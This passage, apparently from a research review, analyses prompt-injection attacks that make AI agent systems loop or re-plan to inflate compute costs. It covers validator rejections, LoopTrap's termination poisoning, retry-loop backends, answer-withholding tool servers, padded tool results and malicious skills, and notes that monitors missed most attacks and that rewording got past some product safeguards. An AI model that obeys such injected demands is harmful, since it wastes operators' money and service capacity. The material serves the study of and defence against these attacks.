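With b = 3 and q = 0.2, this happens once c exceeds 1/6, half the 1/3 that bc > 1 requires. A validator that often rejects good work therefore makes an attack easier.

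*EVOMAL* (2026) uses a similar model for malicious code that spreads through the skills that coding agents write for later use. It multiplies several probabilities to get a reproduction number, ρ. If ρ is below 1, the chance that any infected skill remains after t rounds is at most the starting number of infected skills times ρᵗ. The same bound holds for poisoned sub-tasks. With bc = 0.6 and one poisoned sub-task at the start, the chance that any remain in the fifth round of re-planning is at most 8%. *EVOMAL* notes that its five rounds were too few to distinguish an infection that is dying out from one that will take over. A short test of an agent system has the same limitation when the reproduction number is close to 1.

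### The same mathematics for authority to act

*Spawn Freely, Act Sparingly* (Wang, September 2026) applies branching processes to agents that start other agents. It focuses on authority, the right to take actions that can't be undone, such as deploying code, and treats computing costs separately. New agents begin in a sandbox, where outside controls prevent them from doing harm through such actions. Each agent with authority creates m candidates on average, and each candidate receives authority with probability s, so the reproduction number of authority is ms.

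Wang then assumes that each agent with authority independently causes a catastrophe with a small probability p. There is no harm if the first agent causes none and none occurs in the tree below any of its children, which leads to an equation much like the one for s above. The theorem states what happens to the probability of at least one catastrophe as p approaches zero:

- If ms is below 1, the probability is approximately p/(1 − ms).
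- If ms is exactly 1, it is approximately √(2p/β), where β measures the spread in the number of children with authority.
- If ms is above 1, it approaches the probability that the tree never dies out, however small p becomes.

In Wang's numerical example, where p is 0.5%, the probability of a catastrophe is 1.23% at a reproduction number of 0.6, 9.68% at 1 and 51.86% at 1.4. At 1.4, reducing p to 0.001% lowers the probability only to 51.10%. These are calculations for an idealised system, not measurements of deployed agents.

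The formula for the expected number of agents with authority, 1/(1 − ms), also applies to computing costs. At a reproduction number of 0.6 it gives 2.5, the same factor that turns five heat pump sub-tasks into 12.5. Wang recommends creating many candidates and giving authority to few, so that m can be above 1 while ms stays below 1. This doesn't work for limiting computing costs, because the operator also pays for the candidates that never receive authority. Wang acknowledges that a sandbox process with a reproduction number above 1 can use unlimited computing power even if it does no other harm, and that it needs its own limits.

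The theorem also helps estimate how likely a request is to meet an injected page. If p is the chance that any one sub-task opens such a page, the first case gives the chance that an original sub-task or any of its descendants opens one. With p = 0.5%, a heat pump request with no rejections has a 2.5% chance of meeting the page. With an ordinary rejection rate of 20%, the request has about 12.5 sub-tasks and a chance of about 6%. Re-planning therefore increases both the exposure to an attack and the damage it can do.

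Wang warns that real agents may not fail independently, because they often share a model or a tool. Shared faults can greatly increase the cost. Suppose a fault makes the validator reject everything in 1% of heat pump requests, and the usual 20% in the rest. Its average rejection rate is then 20.8%, and a calculation from that rate gives about 12.5 sub-tasks per request after five rounds. The true average is 0.99 × 11.9 + 0.01 × 1,820 = 30, and most of those sub-tasks come from the 1% of requests with the fault. An operator who monitors only the average rejection rate would underestimate the bill.

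### Do three agents with three reflections cost 27 times as much?

Nested loops can also multiply calls, even if the planner never creates a new sub-task. These loops often consist of reflection, in which an agent reviews and revises its own output. One of the 193 threats in *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, 2026) concerns agents that combine several ways of reasoning. For N agents, each with M reasoning steps, K choices of tool and R reflections, the entry gives an upper bound of (Kᴹ)ᴺ · Rᴺ possible states. With three agents and three reflections each, Rᴺ is 3³ = 27.

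The formula counts the different ways a run could go, which matters to someone who wants to test them all. A single run follows only one of them, so the factor of 27 does not mean the bill is 27 times as large. The entry contains no cost measurements. Nguyen and colleagues compiled their list with the help of generative AI and had a specialist review it.

The amount of compute the system uses depends on how the developers connect the agents. Suppose that each of three agents makes three passes over its work instead of one, and that every pass uses the same amount of compute. If the agents work in sequence, each finishing its passes before the next begins, the system makes nine passes instead of three and uses three times as much compute.

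If the loops are nested, each pass of the first agent starts the second agent's whole loop, and each pass of the second starts the third's. The first agent makes three passes, the second nine and the third 27, so the figure of 27 is right for the innermost agent. The whole system makes 39 passes instead of three, or 13 times as many. Its cost approaches 27 times the original only if the innermost agent accounts for nearly all of the cost. If the three reflections come after a first pass, each loop has four passes. The cost is then four times as high if the loops run in sequence, and the innermost agent makes 64 passes if they are nested.

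The innermost count grows exponentially with nesting because each new level multiplies it by the same number. A fourth level raises it from 27 to 81, and a fifth to 243. The growth isn't factorial, because that would require each new level to multiply the count by more than the previous level did.

Some published designs nest this way. *Small Models Think Better When They Reflect Polycontexturally* (2026) splits a question into three perspectives and can split each of those into three again. A pass of depth n has 3ⁿ end points, or 27 at depth three. *QED* (2026), a system that writes mathematical proofs, sets a separate limit on each of its nested loops. One example allows three decompositions of the problem, two plan revisions per decomposition and three proof attempts per revision, for up to 3 × 2 × 3 = 18 proof attempts. Doubling all three limits would allow 144.

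QED's developers fixed the number of levels, so the multiplier has a known maximum. A planner that can split its own sub-tasks may keep adding levels unless the orchestrator stops it. *AgentSpawn* (2026) proposes a limit of three levels (parent, child and grandchild). If the five heat pump workers count as parents, a validator that rejects everything could cause at most 5 + 15 + 45 = 65 sub-tasks under that limit.

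## How can injected text make a validator keep asking for work?

Injected text can reach a validator inside the draft it is judging. The text can make finished work look unfinished, add a requirement that the planner never set, or prompt more checking. In the best evidence, single agents that judge their own progress took 2.3 to 3.6 times as many steps on average when they read injected text. Injected text can also push a separate validator towards rejecting work, but the experiments that show this stop after one verdict, so they don't measure repeated rejections.

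### From a web page to the validator

An attacker might add a paragraph to a web page about Polish heat pump subsidies. A worker that opens the page may quote the paragraph in its draft, paraphrase it, or follow its instructions, for instance by adding a note that the figures still need confirmation. The validator then reads the result. A validator that opens the sources itself reads the paragraph even if the worker left it out. Text in shared documents and tool results can reach the validator in the same ways.

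Agents can remove injected text when they rewrite messages before passing them on. *From Shield to Target* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study of attacks on AI safety checkers, found that agents in a pipeline removed some kinds of injected text completely but passed on others. In a six-agent system in *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026), injections through messages between agents succeeded 31% of the time. These attacks had various aims, so the figure gives only a rough idea of how often injected text reaches the next agent and affects it.

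Once the validator rejects a draft, the attacker's demand no longer depends on the original paragraph. The orchestrator passes the validator's objection to the worker or the planner as an instruction from inside the system, which both have good reason to trust, even though it began as a sentence on a web page. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey of agents that evaluate other agents' work, warns that adversarial instructions can spread through shared outputs in this way.

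Text can also reach the planner through a worker's report of a failure. *Kaer* (Mallick, Rose and colleagues, 2026) describes how such a report can add sub-tasks or cause endless re-planning. In tests on Magentic-One, a multi-agent system without special defences, 65.0% of attacks on re-planning succeeded with one version of GPT-5.6 and 52.2% with another. However, the worker in these tests was malicious and chose every word of its report, whereas an attacker who controls only a web page needs an honest worker to pass the text on. Some of the attacks also had other aims, such as leaking data, so the success rates don't measure how often a loop would start.

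### Why the validator can't refuse to read

A model has to read the draft's explanation of the subsidy to judge whether it is adequate. The orchestrator can't delete every sentence that calls for more work, because legitimate sources also contain such sentences. For example, a statistics office may mark a sales figure as provisional and advise readers to consult the revised release.

*AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (2026) proves a limit that applies to this choice. The proof compares a situation in which an action is appropriate with one in which the action is wrong, but an attacker has made the agent's information exactly the same. Since the agent can't tell the situations apart, it must take the action with the same probability in both.

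Here the action would be to send back the Polish draft because a notice marks a figure as provisional. If the validator does this in 90% of cases where the notice is real, it also does so in 90% of cases where an attacker forged it. Lowering the rate to 10% would stop most of these attacks, but the validator would then accept most of the drafts with outdated figures. The limit holds only if real and forged notices still look identical after the validator's checks. Looking up the figure at the statistics office could distinguish them, but the operator would have to pay for that extra check.

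### Unfinished work, new requirements and further checks

A false "not finished" verdict leaves the sub-task unchanged. For example, the planner might ask for 600 words and three sources, and the validator might mark a draft incomplete even though it has both. The natural response is to retry, so the number of calls grows linearly with the number of retries. The system re-plans only if the retries run out.

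Like VeriMAP's verifier, others reject correct work even without an attacker. In *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?* (2026), a final verifier rejected 16 of 92 correct results (17%) in retail tasks and 7 of 17 in airline tasks. An experiment on injected text therefore has to compare the rejection rate for work that contains it with the rate for work that doesn't.

An invented requirement changes the standard the work has to meet. For example, injected text might lead the validator to expect a comparison with Slovakia that the planner never requested. If the worker can add the comparison, one retry is enough unless the validator then finds another requirement. If the comparison is too large for the sub-task or needs a tool the worker doesn't have, the planner has to create new sub-tasks.

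Validators can also reject acceptable work by accident. *VerifierBench* (2026) examined checking programs written by an AI model and traced 119 wrong rejections to checks that the task did not justify. Some rejected formats that the task allowed, and others rejected actions that the user had authorised. The cases were chosen for study, so they don't show how common such checks are.

Injected text that demands further checks may make the validator ask for more proof even when it finds nothing wrong with the draft. The worker can then retry and repeat its searches, or the planner can create a separate sub-task for each claim. A draft with six claims could lead to six new sub-tasks, each producing claims that could be checked in turn. Of the three effects, this one is the most likely to cause exponential growth, provided that the demand also affects enough of the new sub-tasks.

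Planted text can make a planner create this kind of unnecessary work. Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Misleading the Planner through Deceptive Resumes*, altered one worker's description, which the planner reads before dividing a task. Some versions distorted how the planner divided the task, and others made each sub-task more demanding. In the worst case, the system used 112% more tokens on tasks from GAIA, although the user's request was unchanged and the workers carried out the plan faithfully. The attack could work even if the planner did not use the worker with the altered description. The planted text was in a description rather than a worker's output, and it did not have to survive repeated rounds of checking.

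### LoopTrap: making an agent doubt that it has finished

*LoopTrap* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, May 2026) introduced the term "termination poisoning" for prompt injection that makes an agent judge a finished task unfinished. It is the most detailed study of the effect.

The attacker in this threat model can change at least one source that the agent will read, such as a web page, a shared document or the output of an outside service, or can publish a malicious plugin. The attacker knows what type of task the agent has, but can't see the agent's instructions, memory or model weights, or change its software. The attacker also can't watch the run and adjust, so all the text has to be written before the agent reads it. The only aim is to prolong the work, so the agent's final answer may still be correct.

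The researchers selected 60 of GAIA's 165 tasks and ran them with eight models. Each agent repeatedly reasoned, used a tool and read the result until it decided to stop. The researchers wrote ten kinds of injected text, adapted the wording to each task and ran every combination five times, for 3,000 runs per model. They measured the step amplification factor, which is the number of steps an agent took under attack divided by the number it took without one.

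The ten strategies fall into four families:

| Family | What the text tries to distort | Strategies | Average step amplification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress manipulation | The agent's estimate of how much is done | 3 | 2.11 to 2.51 |
| Cognitive bias exploitation | Its decision to stop, through appeals to authority, effort already spent or what experts do | 3 | 2.23 to 2.56 |
| Task structure manipulation | What it must do before the task counts as complete | 2 | 1.99 to 2.12 |
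| Reward shaping | How worthwhile it seems to continue | 2 | 2.24 to 2.71 |

Across all strategies and models, the agents took 2.33 times as many steps as usual. The most effective strategy was to praise the agent's work and encourage it to go on, which led to an average of 2.71 times as many steps.

The models differed more than the strategies did. On average, GLM-5 took 1.31 times as many steps, Claude Sonnet 4.5 took 1.95 times as many, and GPT-4o-mini 3.50 times. A strategy that worked well on one model could fail on another. Three strategies slightly shortened the runs of Kimi-K2-Thinking, with factors between 0.89 and 0.94. All eight models are older than the strongest ones now in use, so the fact that they differ widely is more informative than their ranking.

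Agents generally resisted injected text better on tasks with checkable answers. Text that claimed authority multiplied steps by 3.58 on technology questions but by only 1.68 on mathematics. An agent that has solved an equation can check the result by substituting it back in, which gives it a reason to stop that doesn't depend on the injected text. It can't check the answer to a historical question this way, because there is nearly always another source to consult. The heat pump report is closer to the historical question, since a program can confirm that the report has three sources but can't calculate whether the research is complete.

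#### Text adapted to the agent and the task

LoopTrap is also the name of a program that adapts the injected text automatically. It first estimates an agent's weaknesses from eight short runs, four with injected text and four without. It then has GPT-4o write several versions for the task, tries the most promising one on the agent, and revises that version if it fails. It keeps successful patterns for later tasks. The program had 20 rounds for each combination of model and task, with up to three attempts per round.

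The average step amplification rose to 3.57, with a peak of 25. For 86.3% of the combinations, the program found a text that more than doubled the number of steps. Averages for individual models ranged from 2.49 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.31 for Gemini-3-Pro. Gemini-3-Pro had been among the more resistant models in the first experiment, with a factor of 1.74, so resistance to fixed text poorly predicts resistance to adapted text.

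Part of the increase from 2.33 to 3.57 comes from choosing a better strategy for each model. When Xu, Zhu and colleagues used only the best fixed strategy for each model, the average was 2.61.

In one of their examples, GPT-4o was asked which two capitals in a group of Southeast Asian countries are furthest apart, which normally took it about six steps. With a generic injected text, it took seven. With a text that referred to the capitals and suggested several phases of checking, it took 24 steps, many of them spent looking for a table of distances on one website after another. It gave the same answer both times, so an operator who looked only at the answers would have noticed nothing.

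#### How far to trust the figures

The agents in these experiments used simulated tools, so the researchers' software generated the search results and pages. This kept broken links and changing websites from affecting the step counts. But it also means the study can't show how often an agent on the open web would find the attacker's page, or how the attack affects the accuracy of answers.

The adapted attack also requires more access than the threat model suggests, because LoopTrap revises its text after reading a record of the agent's reasoning and actions. The attacker must therefore be able to test the text on the same agent or a close copy. The factor of 2.33 is a better estimate for an attacker who publishes a page and cannot test it first.

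The paper reports that the adapted attack multiplies token use by 3.93 on average, but this figure may be unreliable. For all 48 combinations of model and attack method, the token factor is 1.10 times the step factor, to two decimal places. If tokens and steps had been measured separately, this ratio would probably vary more, because longer runs reread more text and some models write more than others. The step counts are therefore a safer basis for estimates.

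### What carries over to a separate validator?

The agents in LoopTrap did the work and judged it in the same context. Xu, Zhu and colleagues leave multi-agent systems to future work, but suggest an independent module that checks progress against objective criteria as a possible safeguard. They also describe external validation, such as software tests or human approval, as more robust than self-evaluation. A validator that is itself a language model is only partly external, because it still reads text that an attacker may have influenced.

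A separate validator probably shares the worker's weakness. It also has to decide whether work is complete, and for an open-ended report its stopping point is no more objective than the worker's. Three differences could still protect it.

#### A fresh context

Once a single agent reads injected text, the text usually stays in its context for the rest of the run. But a validator that starts each check with a fresh context reads the text again only if the next draft contains it.

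Suppose the injected text reaches each draft with probability r, independently of earlier drafts, and the validator rejects every draft that contains it and accepts all others. The attack causes r/(1 − r) extra attempts on average. That is 0.45 extra attempts per sub-task if r is 0.31, the success rate *Beyond Single-Model Injection* reports for messages between agents, and nine if r is 0.9. The higher value is plausible when the orchestrator gives the worker its old draft to revise, because the injected text may stay in place. A validator that also receives its own earlier objections loses much of the benefit of a fresh context.

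#### A narrower role

A validator has one job, which may make it less likely to follow stray instructions. *ActGuard* (2026) describes a verifier that audits an agent's actions before they happen. The verifier receives suspicious passages as material to examine, separate from its own instructions. When the researchers added text meant to win the verifier's approval, its accuracy stayed stable with all three models they tried. This is good evidence that separation can work, but an attacker who wants rejections may have an easier task, since a validator's instructions already tell it to look for faults.

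The results of Zhou and colleagues support that concern. Six older attacks, most of which tried to distract a model with unrelated work, made a safety checker's reasoning at most 1.2 times as long. Text that resembled the checker's own task made it 13 to 63 times as long, depending on the model. The checker's narrow role therefore protected it against irrelevant requests but not against excessive amounts of its normal work, which for a validator includes calls for more verification. The experiment measured the length of each check but did not test whether a checker would repeatedly send good work back.

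#### A different model

Using different models for the worker and validator can offer some protection, because text that works on one may fail on the other. In LoopTrap, the praise-based strategy multiplied the number of steps by 4.37 with Grok-4 but by only 1.38 with GLM-5. Many systems lack this protection because they use the same model for both roles, as Xu, Zhang and colleagues did with VeriMAP. Even with different models, the attacker doesn't need to deceive the worker, as long as the worker copies the text into its draft. Zhou and colleagues also found that text developed on one small open model worked on models from several large companies.

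The first model's explanation can also mislead a second model that reviews its work. *VisualMontage* (2026) tested agents that had to interpret sequences of genuine images chosen to suggest a false conclusion. Even in the best configuration, about a third of the attacks still succeeded after a second model reviewed the first one's judgement. When the reviewer also received the first agent's confidence and reasons, slightly fewer attacks succeeded overall, but the share accepted with high confidence rose from 30.56% to 68.06%. These attacks aimed to create false beliefs rather than extra work, but they still show why a validator shouldn't treat a worker's account of its own draft as independent evidence.

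### Tests that push a separate judge towards rejection

The closest direct test comes from scientific peer review. Keuper (2025), in *Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Generated Reviews of Scientific Publications*, had ten models review 1,000 papers submitted to a machine learning conference. In one condition, Keuper placed a short passage before the paper, describing it as bad and requesting low scores. Each model acted as a separate judge, since it had not written the papers and had no earlier conversation to influence it.

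Five of the ten models then accepted no papers, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had accepted 94% without the passage. Acceptance fell by about half in two other models, from 98% to 47% and from 89% to 42%. The remaining three hardly changed, but this is weak evidence that they resisted the passage. They had accepted only 6% to 14% of papers without it, so their rates had little room to fall, and more than half of their ratings were values that the review form didn't allow.

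This shows that a fresh context and a single task are not enough to protect a judge from crude injected text. But the passage was at the very start of the material, while text from a web page would usually be somewhere inside a worker's draft. The models also date from 2025 or earlier, and they had no plan specifying exactly what a paper had to contain. A validator with a short list of concrete requirements might resist injection better.

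Most research on manipulated judges studies injected text that makes them more favorable, rather than text that makes them reject work. The injection studies in the review *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) mostly try to inflate scores, and *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026) measures how often injected text raises a paper's score or softens the criticism. This focus makes sense because authors and companies gain from better marks, while forced rejections benefit only someone who wants to cause harm.

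An earlier study, *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword* (2024), tried to force rejections by making safety filters block legitimate requests. A blocked request ends there, so the user loses the service but the operator doesn't pay for another attempt. Keuper's reviewers also gave their verdict only once. Neither experiment sent rejected work back to a worker or planner, so neither measured how many rounds a rejection would cause or what those rounds would cost.

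## How much extra cost has been measured in a single looping agent?

Researchers have measured single agents using anywhere from about a third more tokens to nearly 5,000 times as many. The largest increase comes from a test in which the attacker set the number of retries and no limit ended the run. In complete agent products where researchers counted tokens, usage typically rose by a factor of about 1.4 to 16.

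### A backend that keeps failing the test

*CARI* (Fu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied software projects in which different teams run different components. The test project was a to-do list application with a backend, the server program that stores the items. A coding agent working for another team had to find out why a test of the application failed. The attacker controlled the backend's responses but had no access to the agent's instructions, model, files or tools.

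The test failed because of a real bug in the backend, but the backend returned a message that falsely attributed the failure to a temporary data store. The message included instructions to rebuild the store and rerun the test a set number of times, and it described every failure before the last as expected. The backend returned the same message after each rerun. It therefore acted much like a validator that rejects everything, and the agent acted like a worker that decides for itself whether to try again.

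The next table shows token use on the Python version of the project. Each factor compares attacked runs with normal runs of the same task.

| Model | Normal run | 50 retries | Factor | 100 retries | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5,500 | 1.23 million | 224 | 2.7 million | 491 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 6,200 | 1.46 million | 235 | 3.5 million | 561 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5,100 | 1.60 million | 314 | 4.0 million | 783 |
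| Qwen3-Coder | 3,700 | 1.88 million | 508 | 4.9 million | 1,340 |
| Codestral-2508 | 9,500 | 13.2 million | 1,389 | 45.0 million | 4,755 |

A successful attack with 100 retries used an average of 12.0 million tokens across the five models, about 2,000 times the 6,000 tokens used in a normal run. Codestral accounts for three-quarters of the tokens used in the attacks. Without it, the factor would be about 740.

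At the Claude Opus 4.8 prices given earlier, reading 12 million tokens would cost $60 without caching, or about $6 if nearly all of them came from the cache.

### What the factor of 2,000 means

The attacker chose the number of retries, and in the successful attacks all five models completed exactly 50 or 100 rounds. The cost factor therefore depends on the number in the attacker's message. The agents ran in mini-swe-agent, a research harness with no step limit, so a run ended only when the agent gave a final answer.

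A limit on the validator's rejections would not have helped. VeriMAP, for example, would have counted the whole loop as one attempt by the worker.

The averages also leave out failed attacks, in which the agent stopped early. The omission matters most for GPT-5.4-mini, which completed the 100 retries in only 53% of runs on the Python project. If a failed attack costs about as much as a normal run, the model's expected factor is about 262 instead of 491. For the other four models, 87% to 100% of attacks succeeded, so including the failures would change their factors much less.

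#### Between linear and quadratic growth

Doubling the retries from 50 to 100 multiplied token use by 2.2 for GPT-5.4-mini, by 2.4 to 2.6 for three other models and by 3.4 for Codestral. These increases fall between the doubling that linear growth would produce and the roughly fourfold increase that would come from the earlier formula's quadratic term alone, which counts the rereading of old text.

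Each total can be split into a part proportional to the number of rounds and a part proportional to the square of that number. At 100 retries, the squared part makes up about 18% of the tokens for GPT-5.4-mini and 83% for Codestral. Codestral's share may be higher because it added more text to its context in each round. Two measurements per model are enough to calculate this split but not to test whether the formula fits.

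Even the lowest factor, 491, is higher than one would expect from the number of rounds alone. If each of the 100 rounds had used as many tokens as an entire normal run, the factor would have been about 100.

### The same text works better as a live response

Fu and colleagues also tested whether it matters where the agent meets the injected text. Instead of the retry loop, they used three attacks: collecting account information, stealing an access key and loosening file permissions. They put the same text in a debugging document, in a log file about the failure, or in the backend's live response to the agent's request. The task always told the agent to look at the relevant material, so the text entered its context every time.

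| Where the text appeared | Success with GPT-5.4-mini | Success with Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Debugging document | 8.9% | 2.2% |
| Log file | 35.6% | 57.8% |
| Live response | 93.3% | 97.8% |

Each percentage is based on 45 runs. The differences are large, and the order was the same for all three attacks.

In the heat pump system, a web page about Polish subsidies is like the debugging document, and the validator's objection is like the live response. A worker might ignore a demand on a web page but follow the same demand once the validator repeats it as a reason for rejection. This is an inference, since the experiment included no validator, but it gives operators a reason to check what a validator copies into its objections.

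### Codex and Claude Code

The retry loop also worked on two commercial coding agents, Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code. With GPT-5.4-mini, it succeeded in 7 of 15 runs on Codex, compared with 8 of 15 in the research harness. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, it succeeded in 12 of 15 runs on Claude Code, compared with 14 of 15 in the harness. These differences are too small to show that the products resist the loop better than the harness does.

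The products did much better against some of the other attacks. They initially blocked every attempt to loosen file permissions or add the attacker's login key, but 33% to 47% of those attempts succeeded after the researchers reworded the messages in more general terms. A retry loop contains no obviously dangerous command. It does harm by repeating normal programming tasks, in this case rebuilding temporary data and rerunning a test. In the research harness, an explicit rule against prescribed retries stopped the attack on both of these models.

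A run on Codex or Claude Code counted as a success only if the agent completed all the retries. Fu and colleagues report no token counts for either product, so the factors in the first table may not apply there. Codex, for example, shortens long conversations, which would reduce the rereading.

### A tool that holds back its answer

In *Beyond Max Tokens*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) prolonged an agent's work by delaying a correct answer. Their attacker runs a tool server that follows the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to tools. When an agent calls the tool for a legitimate reason, the server reports progress and requires more calls, each with a long list whose only purpose is to make the model generate text. If the model shortens the list, the server rejects the call and asks for it again. After the last valid call, the server returns the correct answer.

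Under this attack, six models wrote an average of 57,000 to 90,000 tokens per request on two sets of tool-use tasks, compared with 87 to 1,298 without it. In 76% to 96% of attacked requests, the agent went through the long chain of calls and still completed the task. Without the attack, the success rate was 84% to 100%. Because the answers were correct and the text was harmless, three monitors designed to catch unsafe or suspicious behaviour each flagged less than 3% of the attacks.

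Mistral Large had the highest factor, 658. On one of the task sets, it wrote 57,255 tokens when attacked and 87 otherwise. The 57,255 tokens were the lowest total under attack in the experiment. Seed-32B wrote the most on the same tasks, 90,298 tokens, but its factor was only 95 because it normally wrote 950. The models' ranking by factor therefore mostly reflects how little they wrote without an attack.

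The attacked totals are similar because the experiment capped them. The attack was limited to six tool calls of at most 16,384 output tokens each, or about 98,000 tokens in total. These figures exclude input tokens, which also increase with longer chains because the model rereads more text. The tools were simulated and each task needed only one of them, so the results may differ in a system that does longer and more varied work.

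An operator that runs its own hardware would see the harm as slower service. Zhou and colleagues ran a fixed set of ordinary requests on the same machines during the attack, and tokens per second for those requests fell by 35% to 66%.

### Paying repeatedly for the same tool result

*Persistent Billable State* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) focuses on input tokens. The attacker controls the results of a tool that the operator has already approved, pads them with extra text and encourages the agent to request more. The orchestrator keeps these results in the context, so the operator pays for the padding again in each later call.

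In a small test, a document search tool added 400 tokens of padding to only the first of three results, and the next three calls contained 404, 407 and 404 extra input tokens. When the tool padded all three results, the calls contained 404, 812 and 1,214 extra tokens. The operator paid for 2,430 extra tokens in total, although the tool had sent only about 1,200. The excess rose by about 400 with each call, as the quadratic formula predicts.

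The highest factor reported in the main experiments was 14,293. Zhang and colleagues calculated it by dividing the input of a whole session by the input of its first call, so it differs from the amplification factor used so far. Any session with several calls has a factor above 1 by this measure, even without an attack. For Mistral Large, which had the highest factor, the median was 4,337 under the simplest attack and 24 in normal sessions, a ratio of about 180. For Llama-3.3-70B the medians were 40 and 42, so the same attack had no visible effect. All nine attacked sessions with that model ended within two turns.

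The difference in dollars is smaller. The 69 attacked sessions with known prices cost at most $3.40 and on average $0.82, about 59 times the $0.014 average for nine normal sessions. This ratio is approximate because the normal sessions had a different task and the calculation didn't include discounts for cached text.

Much of the cost depends on the number of turns. In a separate comparison, where attacked and normal sessions completed the same kind of task in exactly four turns, the attacked sessions cost 0.88 to 1.31 times as much as the normal ones, with caching taken into account. Padding therefore adds little to the cost of a short run, and becomes expensive mainly when the agent also takes more turns.

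Cutting old text reduces the cost, but it can also remove something the agent needs. When Zhang and colleagues kept all earlier tool results in full, sessions cost 21% to 36% more than when they deleted or summarised them. But on tasks that depended on earlier results, the agents completed only 2 of 12 after deletion, compared with 10 or 11 with summaries.

### Malicious skills

An attacker can also use a skill to cause the extra work. A skill is a package of instructions, and sometimes scripts, that a user installs so an agent can handle a certain kind of task. Many skills come from public collections where anyone can publish.

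#### Clawdrain

Dong, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Clawdrain*, tried a method very similar to the one in *Beyond Max Tokens* on a full installation of OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant. Their skill requires two to five supposed verification stages, each with a long list of numbers, before its script releases the answer.

| Model | Normal cost | Cost under attack | Factor, in money |
|---|---|---|---|
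| Gemini 2.5 Pro | $0.019 | $0.081 to $0.286 | 4.2 to 14.8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | $0.008 | $0.021 to $0.023 | 2.8 to 2.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | $0.187 | $0.743 to $1.011 | 4.0 to 5.4 |

These costs are upper bounds because they use list prices and most of the input came from the cache. In Claude's most expensive run, the attack also kept the agent from returning the requested answer.

The factors are far below those in the simulator for two reasons. First, the agents could write short programs to produce the lists, so no model wrote more than about 5,300 tokens in total, and most of the extra cost came from rereading the context. Second, a normal request in OpenClaw is much larger, at 13,000 to 61,000 input tokens, partly because every call includes the descriptions of the installed skills. The same amount of extra work therefore produces a smaller factor.

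#### Convergent Detour Hijacking

*Convergent Detour Hijacking* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies an attacker with less control, who publishes a malicious skill made only of text and can't change it afterwards. The skill's description leads the agent to select it, and its instructions then add plausible but unnecessary checks that use other, legitimate skills. After a limited number of checks, the agent returns to its original task.

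Across six models and 491 tasks, token use rose by 50% to 81% when each task had its own session, and by 37% to 107% when two tasks shared one. These averages include only tasks where the agent selected the malicious skill and completed the work both with and without it. The agents selected it in at least 78% of tasks, but when three independent users wrote 30 new requests, the agent selected it for only ten. Token use rose by 45% in those ten, which would be about 15% over all 30 if the requests were of similar size and the other 20 were unaffected.

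#### SkillBloat

*SKILLBLOAT* (Zheng and Chen, 2026) searched for the most expensive version of each of 50 skills. A language model wrote 15 malicious versions of each skill, each designed to create a different kind of extra work, then revised the most expensive one five times using records of what the agent had done. The target agents were Claude Code and Codex, with two models each.

The most expensive version of the malicious skill used 5.4 to 10.1 times as many tokens as the original skill on average, depending on the agent and model. In the most extreme case, it used 75.9 times as many. In one example, Codex with GPT-5.5 had to sort the experiences in a meditation diary into four categories. The malicious skill added repeated quality checks, and the agent ran 28 commands instead of three. The cost rose from $0.21 to $5.41.

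These averages probably overstate the amplification from a typical malicious skill, because they use the highest result from about 20 attempts per task. Ordinary runs vary a lot, so the highest result is partly due to chance. For GPT-5.5, writing five more versions without any information about earlier runs raised the average amplification factor from 4.1 to 5.8, and using that information raised it only to 6.0. Chance can't explain all of the amplification, though, because ten of the malicious skills kept 92% of their original amplification on average when Zheng and Chen used them on new inputs.

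Averaging the factors for individual tasks also overstates the increase in total cost. For GPT-5.5, the average factor was 6.0, but the total cost of all 50 tasks rose from $133.34 to $464.31, a factor of only 3.5. Costs evidently rose by smaller factors on the tasks that were already expensive.

### Why these factors can't be ranked

| Study | What the attacker controls | What the factor compares | Factor |
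|---|---|---|---|
| Fu and colleagues | A live backend | All tokens, with and without 100 retries | 491 to 4,755 |
| Zhou and colleagues | A tool server | Output tokens, with and without the attack | 66 to 658 |
| Zhang and colleagues | The results of an approved tool | Input of a whole session and of its first call | Up to 14,293 |
| Dong and colleagues | A skill with a script | Input tokens under attack and in a normal request | 2.7 to 16.4 |
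| Liu and colleagues | A skill with only text | All tokens, where the agent selected the skill and finished | 1.4 to 2.1 |
| Zheng and Chen | A skill rewritten for each task | All tokens, highest attacked run and average normal run | 5.4 to 10.1 on average, 75.9 at most |

Different units and baselines can make similar costs look very different. Zheng and Chen use GPT-5.5 prices of $5 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens. At those prices, the 57,255 output tokens behind the factor of 658 would cost $1.72, excluding input tokens. Gemini's most expensive Clawdrain run, with an input factor of 16.4, would cost $1.13. The first factor is 40 times the second, but the first cost is only about 1.5 times the second. Zhang and colleagues decline to compare their results directly with those of *Beyond Max Tokens* because the settings and measures differ.

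The researchers also decided how long most of these attacks could last: 100 retries in one experiment, six tool calls in another and at most five stages in Clawdrain. A higher factor may therefore mean only that an experiment ran longer. An operator whose system stops after 20 calls can't use any of these factors to forecast its own losses.

The attacks also require different kinds of access. The skill attacks work only after someone has installed the skill, and the backend and tool attacks need a service that the agent contacts repeatedly. Someone who publishes a single page about Polish heat pump subsidies has neither an installed skill nor such a service. The padded results in *Persistent Billable State* are the closest to what a page could do, since a website can also serve long pages that lead to more pages, but the worker would have to keep returning to that site. For a page that a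 worker opens once, the best available estimate is still LoopTrap's average of 2.33 times as many steps.

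## What has been measured in systems of several agents?

Experiments on systems of several agents have mostly measured crashed runs, blocked agents and altered outputs. Few have counted the tokens an attack adds. Yu and colleagues found the clearest increase, a factor of 2.1, when they tested altered worker descriptions. The factor of about 2,000 from Fu and colleagues applies to a single agent. No published experiment appears to have tested whether a manipulated validator can make the number of sub-tasks grow from round to round.

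### The Telephone Loop

*From Monoliths to Swarms* (Malla and Siby, 2026) describes an attack in which two web pages lead two honest agents to hand a task back and forth. The attacker controls only the pages and knows nothing in advance about the agents that visit them.

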